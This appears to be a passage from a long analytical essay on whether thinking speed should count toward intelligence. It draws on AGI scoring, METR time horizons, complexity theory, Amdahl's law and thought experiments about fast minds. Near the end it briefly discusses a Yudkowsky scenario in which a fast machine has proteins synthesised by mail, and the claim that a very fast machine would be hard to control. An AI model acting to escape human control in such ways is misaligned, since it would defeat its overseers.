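| Comparing | Find the names that differ between two lists | 0 |
| Reading | Read a long passage and answer a question about it | 1% |
| Writing | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 1% |
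| Arithmetic | Calculate 9 × 10 × 11 | 1% |
| Simple reaction time | Say "hello" immediately | 0 |
| Choice reaction time | Answer L or R to match an arrow | 0 |
| Inspection time | Find the one character that differs between two strings | 0 |
| Judging a difference | Say which is larger, 5.11 or 5.9 | 0 |
| Using a pointer | Draw as many circles as possible with a virtual mouse | 0 |

A system gets the 1% if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and nothing otherwise. One suggested test of reading speed measures how soon a model begins its answer after receiving 100,000 tokens of text. At 10 tokens a second, a person would need almost three hours to read that much. A model that starts answering after ten seconds is a thousand times as fast, but gets the same 1% as one that barely beats the person. The scoring rule therefore does not support the idea that a machine a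 million times as fast as a person is a million times as intelligent.

Unnecessary thinking counts against the time limit. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often took a long time in its "thinking" mode. The extra reasoning that raises a model's mathematics score can therefore lower its speed score. They also note that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were slow or unable to respond when a task involved images or sound.

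The overall scores were 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. All of the improvement came from the other nine abilities, which rose from 24 points to 54 while speed stayed at 3. Leaving speed out and rescaling the rest to 100% would give 27% and 60%, so including it makes little difference at present. It would matter more for systems with higher scores. A system with full marks for everything else and GPT-5's marks for speed would score 93%, which falls short of AGI on this definition.

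Speed actually accounts for somewhat more than 10% of the score, because another 6% goes to fluency in recalling ideas from memory, which includes producing them quickly, and 1% goes to holding a spoken conversation without long delays. In the current Wechsler test for adults, speed directly accounts for a seventh of the score.

Hendrycks and colleagues include speed because psychologists found it to be one of the broad abilities on which people differ. They weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting the whole profile because a single total can hide a serious weakness, such as having almost no long-term memory.

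I find the first reason weak for machines. A speed subtest is useful in a human battery because quick people tend to be good at reasoning too, so two minutes of copying symbols can help predict a person's other abilities. The same may not be true of AI systems, and the comparisons above give no sign that it is. Two studies from 2024, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, found that AI systems' scores correlate with the amount of computation used to train them. A better argument for counting speed is that a well-educated adult can answer a simple question at once, and a system that can't do so lacks an ability that people have.

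Some of the tasks also measure something different when a machine takes them. In the human inspection-time test, the lines disappear after a fraction of a second and the person can take as long as they like to answer. The AI version leaves the two strings in view and times the answer, so it measures something closer to reaction time. A model's reaction time depends on the network connection and on how busy the data centre is. Sol could earn a higher AGI score on Ultrafast than on the Standard service while giving the same answers, even though the score is supposed to measure what the model itself can do.

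### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, also uses time, but it times the people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took skilled people anything from a few seconds to many hours. They then recorded which tasks each AI system could complete and fitted a curve, which can be written as

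P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the system's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes or in five hours, and its horizon would be the same because only success counts.

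A rising horizon means that the machine succeeds at tasks that take people longer. It does not measure the machine's speed or how long it can work on its own. Human time is used as a proxy for difficulty. This works tolerably well for programming, where longer jobs usually have more places to go wrong, but it would work badly for arithmetic. Multiplying a thousand pairs of large numbers by hand takes days, while a cheap calculator chip does it almost instantly.

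*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier METR experiment, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven problems in AI research and the same time limits. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents led at two hours because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they sooner ran out of ways to improve it. Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so the point at which the experts overtook them is out of date.

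## Mathematical theory: definitions of intelligence and what a speed-up buys

Hendrycks and colleagues gave speed 10% of their AGI score. Researchers who define intelligence with a formula also have to decide how much weight to give speed, and the best-known formula gives it none.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on definitions by many experts and defines intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to them, such as a game or a maze. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. The agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward, which can be at most 1.

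There are infinitely many possible environments, so a plain average won't work. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight:

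Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), μ is an environment, V is the expected total reward, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 30-bit one about a billionth. Deep Blue would score very low, however fast it searched, because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have led to reward, because that program can learn something in almost any environment.

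The formula measures time in turns rather than seconds, and the environment doesn't change until the agent moves, so a program run on a chip a million times as fast chooses the same actions and gets the same score. The highest possible score would go to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment and every possible future before each move, but no computer could run it at any speed.

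Legg and Hutter deliberately left time out of their definition of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had defined it as the "ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals", but Legg and Hutter call such conditions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real agent has limited resources, the limits already affect what it achieves, so the definition need not mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, they argue, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

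The rat example is a good argument against rewarding small brains, but a weaker one against rewarding speed, because many people would call a rat cleverer than themselves if it solved the same problems in a thousandth of the time. The "superfluous" argument also allows speed to matter. If the environment keeps changing while an agent thinks, a slow agent has to act before it has finished thinking, and its actions get worse. Speed then raises the score, but only by improving the agent's actions.

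### Adding time to complexity

K has a practical defect, which is that no general method can calculate it. You could try running every short program to see which ones produce a given string, but some would run forever, and there is no general way to tell those from programs that are merely slow. The computer scientist Leonid Levin avoided this problem in 1973 by adding a charge for running time:

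Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log₂(running time of p)]

where p is any program that produces x. Suppose a 50-bit program produces a string in 2⁴⁰ steps, and a 60-bit program does it in 2¹⁰. The shorter program wins on K. On Kt it scores 50 + 40 = 90, and the longer one wins with 60 + 10 = 70. Anyone who has found the 60-bit program can now give up on any other 50-bit program after 2²⁰ steps, because by then it has no chance of scoring below 70. The search therefore comes to an end.

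The logarithm comes from a method called *universal search*, which tries all programs and gives the shorter ones more time. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) gives the longest it can take as

2^(length of p) × running time of p

and Kt is the logarithm of that. Making a program a million times as fast lowers its Kt by log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, which is also the effect of making it 20 bits shorter.

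Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used Kt in 1998 to build the C-test, a set of letter puzzles like those in IQ tests. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter: m) has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter: g) interleaves two patterns and has a complexity of 12. These figures rate how hard each question is, and they include the running time of the program that generates the sequence. They do not depend on how quickly anyone answers.

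In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an "anytime" intelligence test, in which an agent interacts with a series of environments. The examiner can stop at any point and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. According to *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), they used a variant of Kt that ensures each interaction ends quickly. Writing Kt′ for this variant, the chance of picking an environment is roughly in proportion to

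2^(−Kt′(μ))

so slow environments rarely come up. The agent's own speed matters as well, because the test runs on a real clock. A faster agent gets through more turns before the examiner stops, and has more opportunities to learn. If its score is the average reward per turn, extra turns are worth nothing to an agent that doesn't learn from them.

### Efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, since a developer can give a system skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at unfamiliar tasks. In outline, each task contributes

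skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives in training. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the solution it still has to work out after learning to do perfectly in training. The full formula averages over tasks T and possible courses of training C:

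I = Avg over T of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here ω is the value placed on the task, θ is the level of skill required, Pr(C) is the probability of a course of training C that gets the system to that level, GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25, before weighting for value and skill. The second needs experience of 0.7 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.625, which is half as much. The second system's score would be the same if it ran a thousand times as fast and finished its training first. Chollet describes intelligence as a "rate", by which he means skill per unit of information rather than per second.

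He accepts that other kinds of efficiency could go into the formula, including time, computation and energy. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds some of them to a measure designed with living things in mind:

score = viability × skill gained ÷ (data cost + energy cost + development cost + time cost)

where viability reflects how well the system keeps itself going. If time made up 40% of the total cost, learning infinitely fast would multiply the score by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. But somebody has to decide how many training examples or joules an hour is worth, and there is no natural exchange rate between them. The importance of speed in such a score therefore depends on that person's choice.

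### Learning as a way to save time

The best case for including time in the definition of intelligence comes from problems whose answers are easy to check. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. You can probably confirm quickly that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but finding the factors of 1,591 yourself would take longer. A machine with unlimited time could solve any problem of this kind by trying every possible answer, without needing to learn anything.

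Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, call a system that works this way a savant. They argue that researchers should measure intelligent behaviour by successes per unit of time or computation, because learning is valuable mainly for the time it saves. Their starting point is a result by Levin and Ray Solomonoff. If A is the best possible program for a task, a universal solver that knows nothing about the task needs at most

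2^(length of A) × running time of A

For a program only 100 bits long, that is about 10³⁰ times as long as A takes. Training can reduce this enormous factor. Achille and Soatto prove that, at best,

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the number of bits of information that the training data D share with the solution h. Twenty bits of shared information can therefore save as much time as a chip a million times as fast. Another 20 bits would save a further factor of a million, while engineers would have to make the chip a million times faster all over again.

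The result assumes a reliable way to check answers and a system that makes the best possible use of its data. Few real systems have either, and most questions in politics or medicine can't be checked quickly. The result also measures time in steps of computation, so the comparison with a faster chip holds only if the chip takes the same steps in less time.

### A table of every conversation

Aaronson uses a thought experiment to explain why it matters how fast a program's resource needs grow. Suppose two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one of them decides the other is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a particular person would say next in each one. A machine that only looked up the right row would talk exactly like that person and pass any conversation test of that length.

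The table would have about 2^(10²⁰) rows, a number with 30 quintillion digits. Aaronson cites an upper limit of roughly 10¹²² bits (about 2⁴⁰⁵) for any process we could observe. At one bit per character of English, a table of that size could cover conversations of about 400 characters, or 80 words, and a limit a million times higher would add four words.

A lookup table of conversational replies needs very little calculation to find each one. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the table as a way of using memory to avoid computing. It would be extremely fast if speed were measured in steps, but a signal would need billions of years to cross a table the size of the observable universe.

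Aaronson was responding to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that computers can't match human mathematicians. A finite lookup table could pass any conversation test of fixed length, so nobody can say that a computer could never pass one. Penrose would have to argue that every program capable of passing needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table's memory does. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for that, and anyone who thinks the brain is an efficient computer has good reason to doubt it.

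Other philosophers have drawn a stronger conclusion. A program small enough to fit in a real computer can't store every conversation, so it must contain something like concepts and reasoning to pass. On their view, whether a machine has a mind depends partly on how its need for computing resources grows. Aaronson finds this interesting but declines to endorse it. Legg and Hutter reject it, since they would judge even a gigantic lookup table only by its performance.

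On large problems, a chip's speed matters much less than how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose one program needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, another needs n² steps, and the first runs on a chip a million times as fast. The first program finishes sooner up to a size of 29, but the second finishes sooner from 30 onwards. At a size of 60, the second is about 300 million times as fast. This is why computer scientists often ignore constant factors, which Aaronson describes as too sensitive to the details of technology.

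Complexity theorists can ignore constant factors because they study problems of ever-increasing size. For a problem of fixed size, a constant factor can matter a great deal, since a million-fold speed-up reduces a 12-day computation to about one second.

### What a million-fold speed-up buys

The benefit of a speed-up can be measured by how much larger a problem the faster machine can finish in the same time. The table shows this increase for Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of a 10,000-fold speed-up and for Vinge's figure of a million.

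| Steps needed | Example | 10,000 times as fast | 1,000,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Reading n pages | 10,000 times as many pages | 1,000,000 times as many |
| n² | Comparing every pair of n items | 100 times as many items | 1,000 times as many |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices | 13 more choices | 20 more |
| 35ⁿ | Searching n half-moves ahead in chess | 2.6 more half-moves | 3.9 more |

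A half-move is one player's turn, and 35 is a common estimate of the number of legal moves in a typical position. If the cost is 2ⁿ, every extra choice doubles the work. A million is about twenty doublings, so the faster machine can handle 20 more choices, whether it could previously manage 30 or 300. In chess, each extra half-move multiplies the work by 35, and

log(1,000,000) ÷ log(35) = 3.9

A better algorithm can change these figures more than a faster chip can. Plain search examines every reply to every move. With alpha-beta pruning, a chess program that has found one reply that ruins a move can skip the others. If moves are examined in the best possible order, this reduces the work from 35ⁿ to roughly 35^(n ÷ 2). A search eight half-moves deep then needs about 3 million final positions instead of 2.3 trillion. This 750,000-fold saving is almost as large as the million-fold speed-up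 and requires no new hardware. It also makes faster hardware more useful, because the same million-fold speed-up now adds almost eight half-moves instead of four.

Sometimes an idea removes the need to search. Anyone who counts 1,001 pigeons and 1,000 holes can see immediately that the pigeons won't fit one to a hole. Aaronson describes programs that didn't use this idea and tried one arrangement after another. Mathematicians have proved that large classes of such methods need exponentially many steps. A faster chip would let these programs handle a few more pigeons, but counting works for any number.

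Exponential running times don't give people an advantage over machines. Aaronson sees no reason to believe that people can solve the hardest search problems efficiently either. In practice, both settle for good enough answers, which often take far less work to find than the best one. Being able to solve slightly larger problems can also make a big difference. For example, a chess player who reliably saw two full moves (four half-moves) further than an otherwise equal opponent would have a large advantage.

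### Amdahl's law

All these figures assume that the whole job runs faster. Usually only part of it does. The rule for such cases takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part you can speed up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the original time is 1, the part you can't speed up still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p ÷ s. The calculation for Ultrafast's office tasks was an example of this rule.

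Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of other work. If the thinking runs a million times as fast, it takes less than five minutes, but the project still takes a year. Even infinitely fast thinking can't make the project more than ten times as fast.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
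| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

For a whole project to go 10,000 times as fast, everything apart from thinking could take at most one ten-thousandth of the original time. In a ten-year project, that is about nine hours.

The law also applies to adding processors, with p as the share of a computation that can run in parallel. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 reply to Bostrom, similarly argues that more hardware may do little for a machine whose main algorithms don't parallelize well.

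### Research that waits for experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, made a similar argument about science in 2008 on his blog, The Technium. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that clever enough thinking can solve any problem, and called it "a confusion between intelligence and work". His main example was ageing. Discovering how cells age takes experiments as well as thought, and those experiments can't run faster than the cells grow. In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he added that solving problems also takes data, experience and creativity.

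*Think Twice* (2013), a reply that quotes Kelly at length, includes his argument that physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepted that computers could simulate a cell at high speed, but said that scientists would still have to test the simulation against real cells, in real time. He hoped fast machines would speed up discovery significantly, and was arguing only against instant results.

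*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* extends the argument from laboratories to factories, power supplies and legal permits, all of which take time to arrange. One commenter replied with a scenario from Yudkowsky in which a fast-thinking machine works out how proteins fold and emails a DNA sequence to a company. The company posts back proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build others. The critic answered that a parcel holds very little protein, and that producing more would require laboratories. The scenario also depends on the design working within a few attempts. If it took 50 attempts and each parcel took a week to arrive, delivery alone would take nearly a year.

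The best reply to Kelly is that thinking can reduce the amount of experimental work. Amdahl's law treats that work as fixed, but in research

total time = number of rounds × (thinking time + waiting time)

and a better thinker may need fewer rounds. Suppose a project has 100 rounds, each with nine days of thinking and one of waiting. Infinitely fast thinking cuts it from 1,000 days to 100. If the extra thought also reduces the number of rounds to 10, the project takes 10 days, and the overall speed-up is a hundredfold.

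*Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experiments: running them faster, running them more efficiently, running many at once and choosing better ones. To see how much time the last two could save, suppose a scientist has 1,000 possible explanations, exactly one of which is right, and each test takes a week. Testing them one by one would take about 500 weeks on average. If she could design tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations, she would need only 10 weeks. With 1,000 laboratories, she could test every explanation in one week.

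Choosing tests more cleverly cannot get the halving method much below 10 tests, because each test has only two outcomes and ten tests can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities. Many real experiments rule out far less than half of the remaining possibilities. Running all the tests at once avoids the wait, but someone must first build a lot of equipment.

Simulation can replace some experiments, subject to the computing requirements in the speed-up table. An exact simulation of n interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, generally needs around 2ⁿ numbers, so a million-fold speed-up makes room for about 20 more particles. Scientists can simulate much larger systems with approximations, but they usually have to compare an approximation with an experiment to find out how far to trust it.

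*Think Twice* also argues that people often have all the evidence they need and miss the answer. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flights took place in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody used a microscope to discover cells until the seventeenth century. These cases count against Kelly's view that the need for experiments is usually the main limit on discovery. They are also poor evidence for the value of speed, since people had many centuries to think of a balloon. They lacked the idea, or perhaps a reason to look for it.

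The same essay mentions a study in which half of the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon of only 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to describe. It suggests that a good enough thinker might make scientific breakthroughs from as little data. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, and picking one of 5,000 familiar faces takes only about 12 bits, so the portrait contained more than enough information. A scientist looking for an unknown mechanism has no such list to choose from.

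The benefit of thinking faster depends heavily on the field. A mathematician can prove a theorem without a laboratory, and a programmer's experiments run on computers that may also get faster. Biologists can screen thousands of chemicals in parallel. But a trial of whether a drug still works after five years takes at least five years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Proving for the first time that the sign is reliable may take just as long.

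## Thought experiments, and the objection that speed is an arbitrary metric

Estimates of what faster thinking would achieve usually assume a thinker who is good enough for the job. Some thought experiments drop that assumption.

### The fast dog

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight, but allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the mind first. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used the dog example to argue against runaway machine intelligence. He wrote that a faster dog would still be unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training.

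In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that nobody has done the experiment. He argued that a dog's brain is a network of neurons much like a human one, so with thousands of years of training it might learn to play decent chess. He added that some people have nearly normal abilities despite missing most of their brain, which suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on particular brain structures. He pointed out that Intel's 286 processor, from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster.

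The comparison with the processor is weak. A 286 can run any program that fits in its memory, but somebody has to write the speech-recognition program first. The cases of brain damage all involve human brains, so they don't show what a dog's brain could learn. A ten-year-old dog also doesn't seem even slightly closer to playing chess than a puppy, which is some evidence against the idea that a dog only lacks time.

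Training a fast dog would be difficult too. If its mind ran a million times as fast as normal, a one-second command would seem to last almost 12 days. The dog would get far less teaching per year of its own experience than an ordinary dog, unless its teacher were equally fast.

In *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human or dog brain would become superintelligent if it ran fast enough. He noted that any person of normal intelligence, given enough paper, time and patience, could carry out any computer program by hand. A fast enough person could therefore produce the output of a superintelligent program.

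This is true in principle, but it would take an enormous speed-up. A language model with 70 billion weights needs 140 billion operations for each token. At ten seconds an operation, a person would take about 44,000 years to produce one token by hand, and a person a million times as fast would still take 16 days. Somebody would also have to supply the program, which would contain most of the intelligence. A dog can't follow written instructions, so only the human could use this method.

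Sandberg (1997), replying on the same list, distinguished the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He thought speeding up a mind improves only the second, and that a dog copied into a computer would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia.

### A human mind at high speed

The case for speed is strongest when the mind is already capable. A *whole brain emulation* would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Nobody has built one. A transhumanist *FAQ* from the 1990s describes a hypothetical emulation that runs a thousand times as fast as a brain. The world would seem a thousand times slower to it, and it could think a thousand times as many thoughts in the same period.

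Bostrom (2014) considers higher speeds in a passage reprinted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). At 10,000 times normal speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The table shows how long some events would seem to last.

| Event | 1,000 times as fast | 10,000 times as fast | 1,000,000 times as fast |
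|---|---|---|---|
| A cup falls one metre (0.45 seconds) | 7.5 minutes | 75 minutes | 5 days |
| A friend says one word (0.4 seconds) | 7 minutes | 67 minutes | 5 days |
| An eight-hour working day passes | 11 months | 9 years | 900 years |
| A 2 GHz computer ticks | 2 million times a second | 200,000 times a second | 2,000 times a second |

Bostrom gives the example of a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed, to which a falling teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. The fall would actually seem to take only a little over an hour, but the mind would still have time to order a replacement before the cup landed.

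The last row of the table shows a practical problem. To an emulation running at 10,000 times normal speed, an ordinary computer would seem slower than a home computer of the 1970s. In a four-hour afternoon, the emulation would experience about four and a half years, which is ample time to write a thesis that needs only thought and material already in memory. If the thesis needs computer analysis, interviews or experiments, those would limit how quickly the emulation could finish, as Amdahl's law implies.

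The thought experiment also assumes that the mind stays sane. Vinge expected a fast but otherwise human mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times normal speed, the mind would experience more than 57,000 years in three weeks of outside time, and no human has lived to 130.

Even so, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents such speeds as Bostrom's reply to people who think intelligence has an upper limit. Like Vinge's prisoner, a fast enough machine would be very hard to control, even if a person could have had every one of its thoughts.

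### The slow genius and the quick mediocrity

Suppose an exam has ten problems, from easy to very hard. A slow genius takes an hour over each and solves all ten. A quick but mediocre candidate takes six minutes over each but can solve only the four easiest. After one hour, the quick candidate leads four to one. The genius draws level after four hours and wins ten to four if the exam lasts ten hours. A thousandfold increase in speed would let the quick candidate solve the four easiest problems sooner, but not the other six.

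The result depends on what makes the hard problems hard. Suppose instead that the quick candidate has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem on each six-minute attempt, independent of earlier attempts, and can recognise a correct answer. Each hard problem would then take ten attempts on average, and the whole exam about 64 attempts, or 6.4 hours. The quick candidate would usually beat the genius even without a deadline.

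Speed is a good substitute for ability on problems that a thinker can solve with luck or persistence, but a poor one on problems beyond its ability. Brown and colleagues found both kinds among real software faults when they gave an AI model 250 attempts at each.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

Bostrom's book separates three ways in which a system could far exceed human intelligence. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises them:

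- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best on tasks that split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. The comparison is with what people can do and other animals can't.

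In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, ten ordinary people working at once might be only a little faster than one, and therefore much slower than one person working at ten times normal speed. But a group can combine different knowledge and approaches, so one fast person isn't always better than ten ordinary ones.

In 1998, Bostrom refused to call companies or the scientific community superintelligences, partly because nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community in real time. His later category of collective superintelligence allows for such groups, but a group can still respond much more slowly than its members.

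In the discussion below the guide, a reader claims that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The reader blames poor organisation and the limited attention that scientists can give to one another's work. Others think earlier scientists made the easier discoveries. Which explanation is right affects how much speed would help, because a single fast mind wouldn't have to wait for colleagues to read its papers, but it would run out of easy discoveries just as a large community does. The reader's counts are informal, and nobody in the discussion had data to decide between the explanations.

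Each kind of superintelligence has a different *direct reach*, meaning the tasks it can do well itself. Bostrom argues that their *indirect reach* is the same, because each could eventually create the others. A fast human mind that couldn't solve a problem might spend thousands of subjective years designing a mind that could.

This makes a speed superintelligence more important than its own abilities suggest. The conclusion depends on humans being able to design a better mind, given enough time and the necessary experiments. A fast dog could not design one, which is why the dog and the emulation lead to opposite conclusions about the value of speed.

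### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

In Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, indirect reach becomes a repeating process. An *intelligence explosion* happens if machines design more intelligent machines, which design more intelligent ones still. A *speed explosion* happens if machines design faster processors, run on those processors, and so finish the next design sooner. If every doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own time, the doublings take

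2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and speed would become infinite after four years if physics allowed it. Chalmers accepts that it doesn't, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are close to the physical limits.

Either explosion could happen without the other, though Chalmers notes that they work well together. In his example, each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the one before:

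| Generations | Time taken | Speed | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 years | 32 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 1,024 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 1 million | 6.7 |

If the machines gained only speed, the last column would stay at 1. If they gained only intelligence, they would still reach 6.7, but it would take 40 years. The 10% gains therefore determine how intelligent the machines become, and the gains in speed shorten the time it takes.

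The timetable counts only the designers' thinking time. If making each new chip took three months, 20 generations would take an extra five years. The last column also requires a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something. Walsh points out that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, and Chalmers accepts that his argument needs a scale that matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

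Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence. The Foresight Institute assumes the opposite when it includes speed in IQ. Both assumptions are choices about how to define intelligence, but Chalmers's has the advantage of keeping speed and intelligence separate.

He also doubts that brain emulation alone would lead to greater intelligence, because beyond a certain point, a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer. Fast emulations might still speed up the search for a better design.

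### The choice of unit

The objection that speed is an arbitrary measure of intelligence combines several claims, the simplest of which is that the unit is arbitrary. The machine's advantage ranges from about 18-fold to 10-million-fold, depending on whether one compares clock ticks with neural spikes, matrix multiplications with neural steps, or tokens with spoken words.

The best reply is to time a person and a machine on the same complete task. If the person takes an hour and the machine takes a minute, the machine is 60 times as fast in any unit of time. Someone still has to choose the task, and Erdil's estimates for writing and for multiplication were very far apart. Comparing a machine's speed with a person's therefore takes many numbers, one for each task, and any single figure depends on which task its author chose to time.

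The second is a good unit for psychologists, but using it doesn't settle what they are measuring, as Weigard and colleagues' results on drift rate showed.

### Exchange rates between speed and quality

A different claim is that speed and quality of thought can't be measured on a common scale. Nobody can say how many times faster a mediocre physicist would have to think to equal Einstein. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a 10% weight in their AGI score, but others could choose a different weight.

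For a particular task, researchers can measure how much extra thinking time it takes to match better judgement. In the chess matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish, on the hardware they used, AlphaZero's better judgement made up for a roughly thirtyfold disadvantage in thinking time.

The rate can be completely different in another game. Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the universal intelligence formula, uses the example of noughts and crosses in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). The game has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, and extra speed can't improve the moves of a player who knows it. A player whose strategy ignores the opponent's threats won't improve by playing faster either. Exchange rates exist, but each applies to a particular task, so we can't use them to convert a general speed-up into IQ points.

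### Energy and data as rival yardsticks

Critics can also object that people chose speed because machines win on it. Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, describes a test that shows how easily this can happen. The task is to find the pixel of a particular colour in a large image, presented as a table of numbers, in under five seconds. This is trivial for a computer, but the time limit makes it impossible for a person.

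Winchell would measure energy instead of speed. In his version of Turing's test, the interrogator sees each answer along with the energy the player used to produce it. Winchell accepts that the imagined instrument for measuring this would be impossible to build in practice. He expects machines to eventually match or beat human energy efficiency on most tasks.

On some tasks, electronic circuits already use less energy than brains. A brain uses 20 watts and a person speaks a little over three tokens a second, so each token takes about 6 joules. The Taalas chip uses about 200 watts to write up to 17,000 tokens a second, or about 0.012 joules per token, around 500 times less than a brain. Winchell's example is adding 34,957 to 70,764, which takes a person about 30 seconds. A brain uses about 600 joules in that time, while a pocket calculator needs a tiny fraction of a joule to do the same sum.

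The brain uses less energy than a chip when it can answer without much work. A person who sees the answer to a question in one second uses 20 joules, while a Taalas chip that wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before answering would use 60. The brain's advantage is greater when the machine has to copy how a brain works. The imagined device with a multiplier for every synapse would use 750,000 times a brain's power to think 10,000 times as fast, or 75 times as much energy for each thought.

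People are more clearly ahead on data efficiency. Somebody who listened to speech for 12 hours a day would hear about a billion tokens in 20 years. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model on the Taalas chip, on about 15 trillion, or 15,000 times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the person also learns from sight, touch and experiment, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. But it fits Chollet's view that a system can be highly skilled without being an efficient learner.

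The objection holds against anyone who measures only ticks per second, but it would apply equally to a critic who chose energy efficiency or data efficiency because brains do better on them. The useful measure depends on what is scarce. An engineer designing a phone has little power to spare, a doctor studying a rare disease has few cases to learn from, and a pilot with a failed engine has little time.

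### Quickness as a cultural value

Some psychologists argue that prizing quickness is just a habit of certain cultures. Robert Sternberg has long criticised the assumption that "smart is fast". In his experiments, better reasoners spent more time than others planning their overall approach to a problem and less time on the details of each step. Schirner and colleagues later found that high scorers were slower on hard puzzles.

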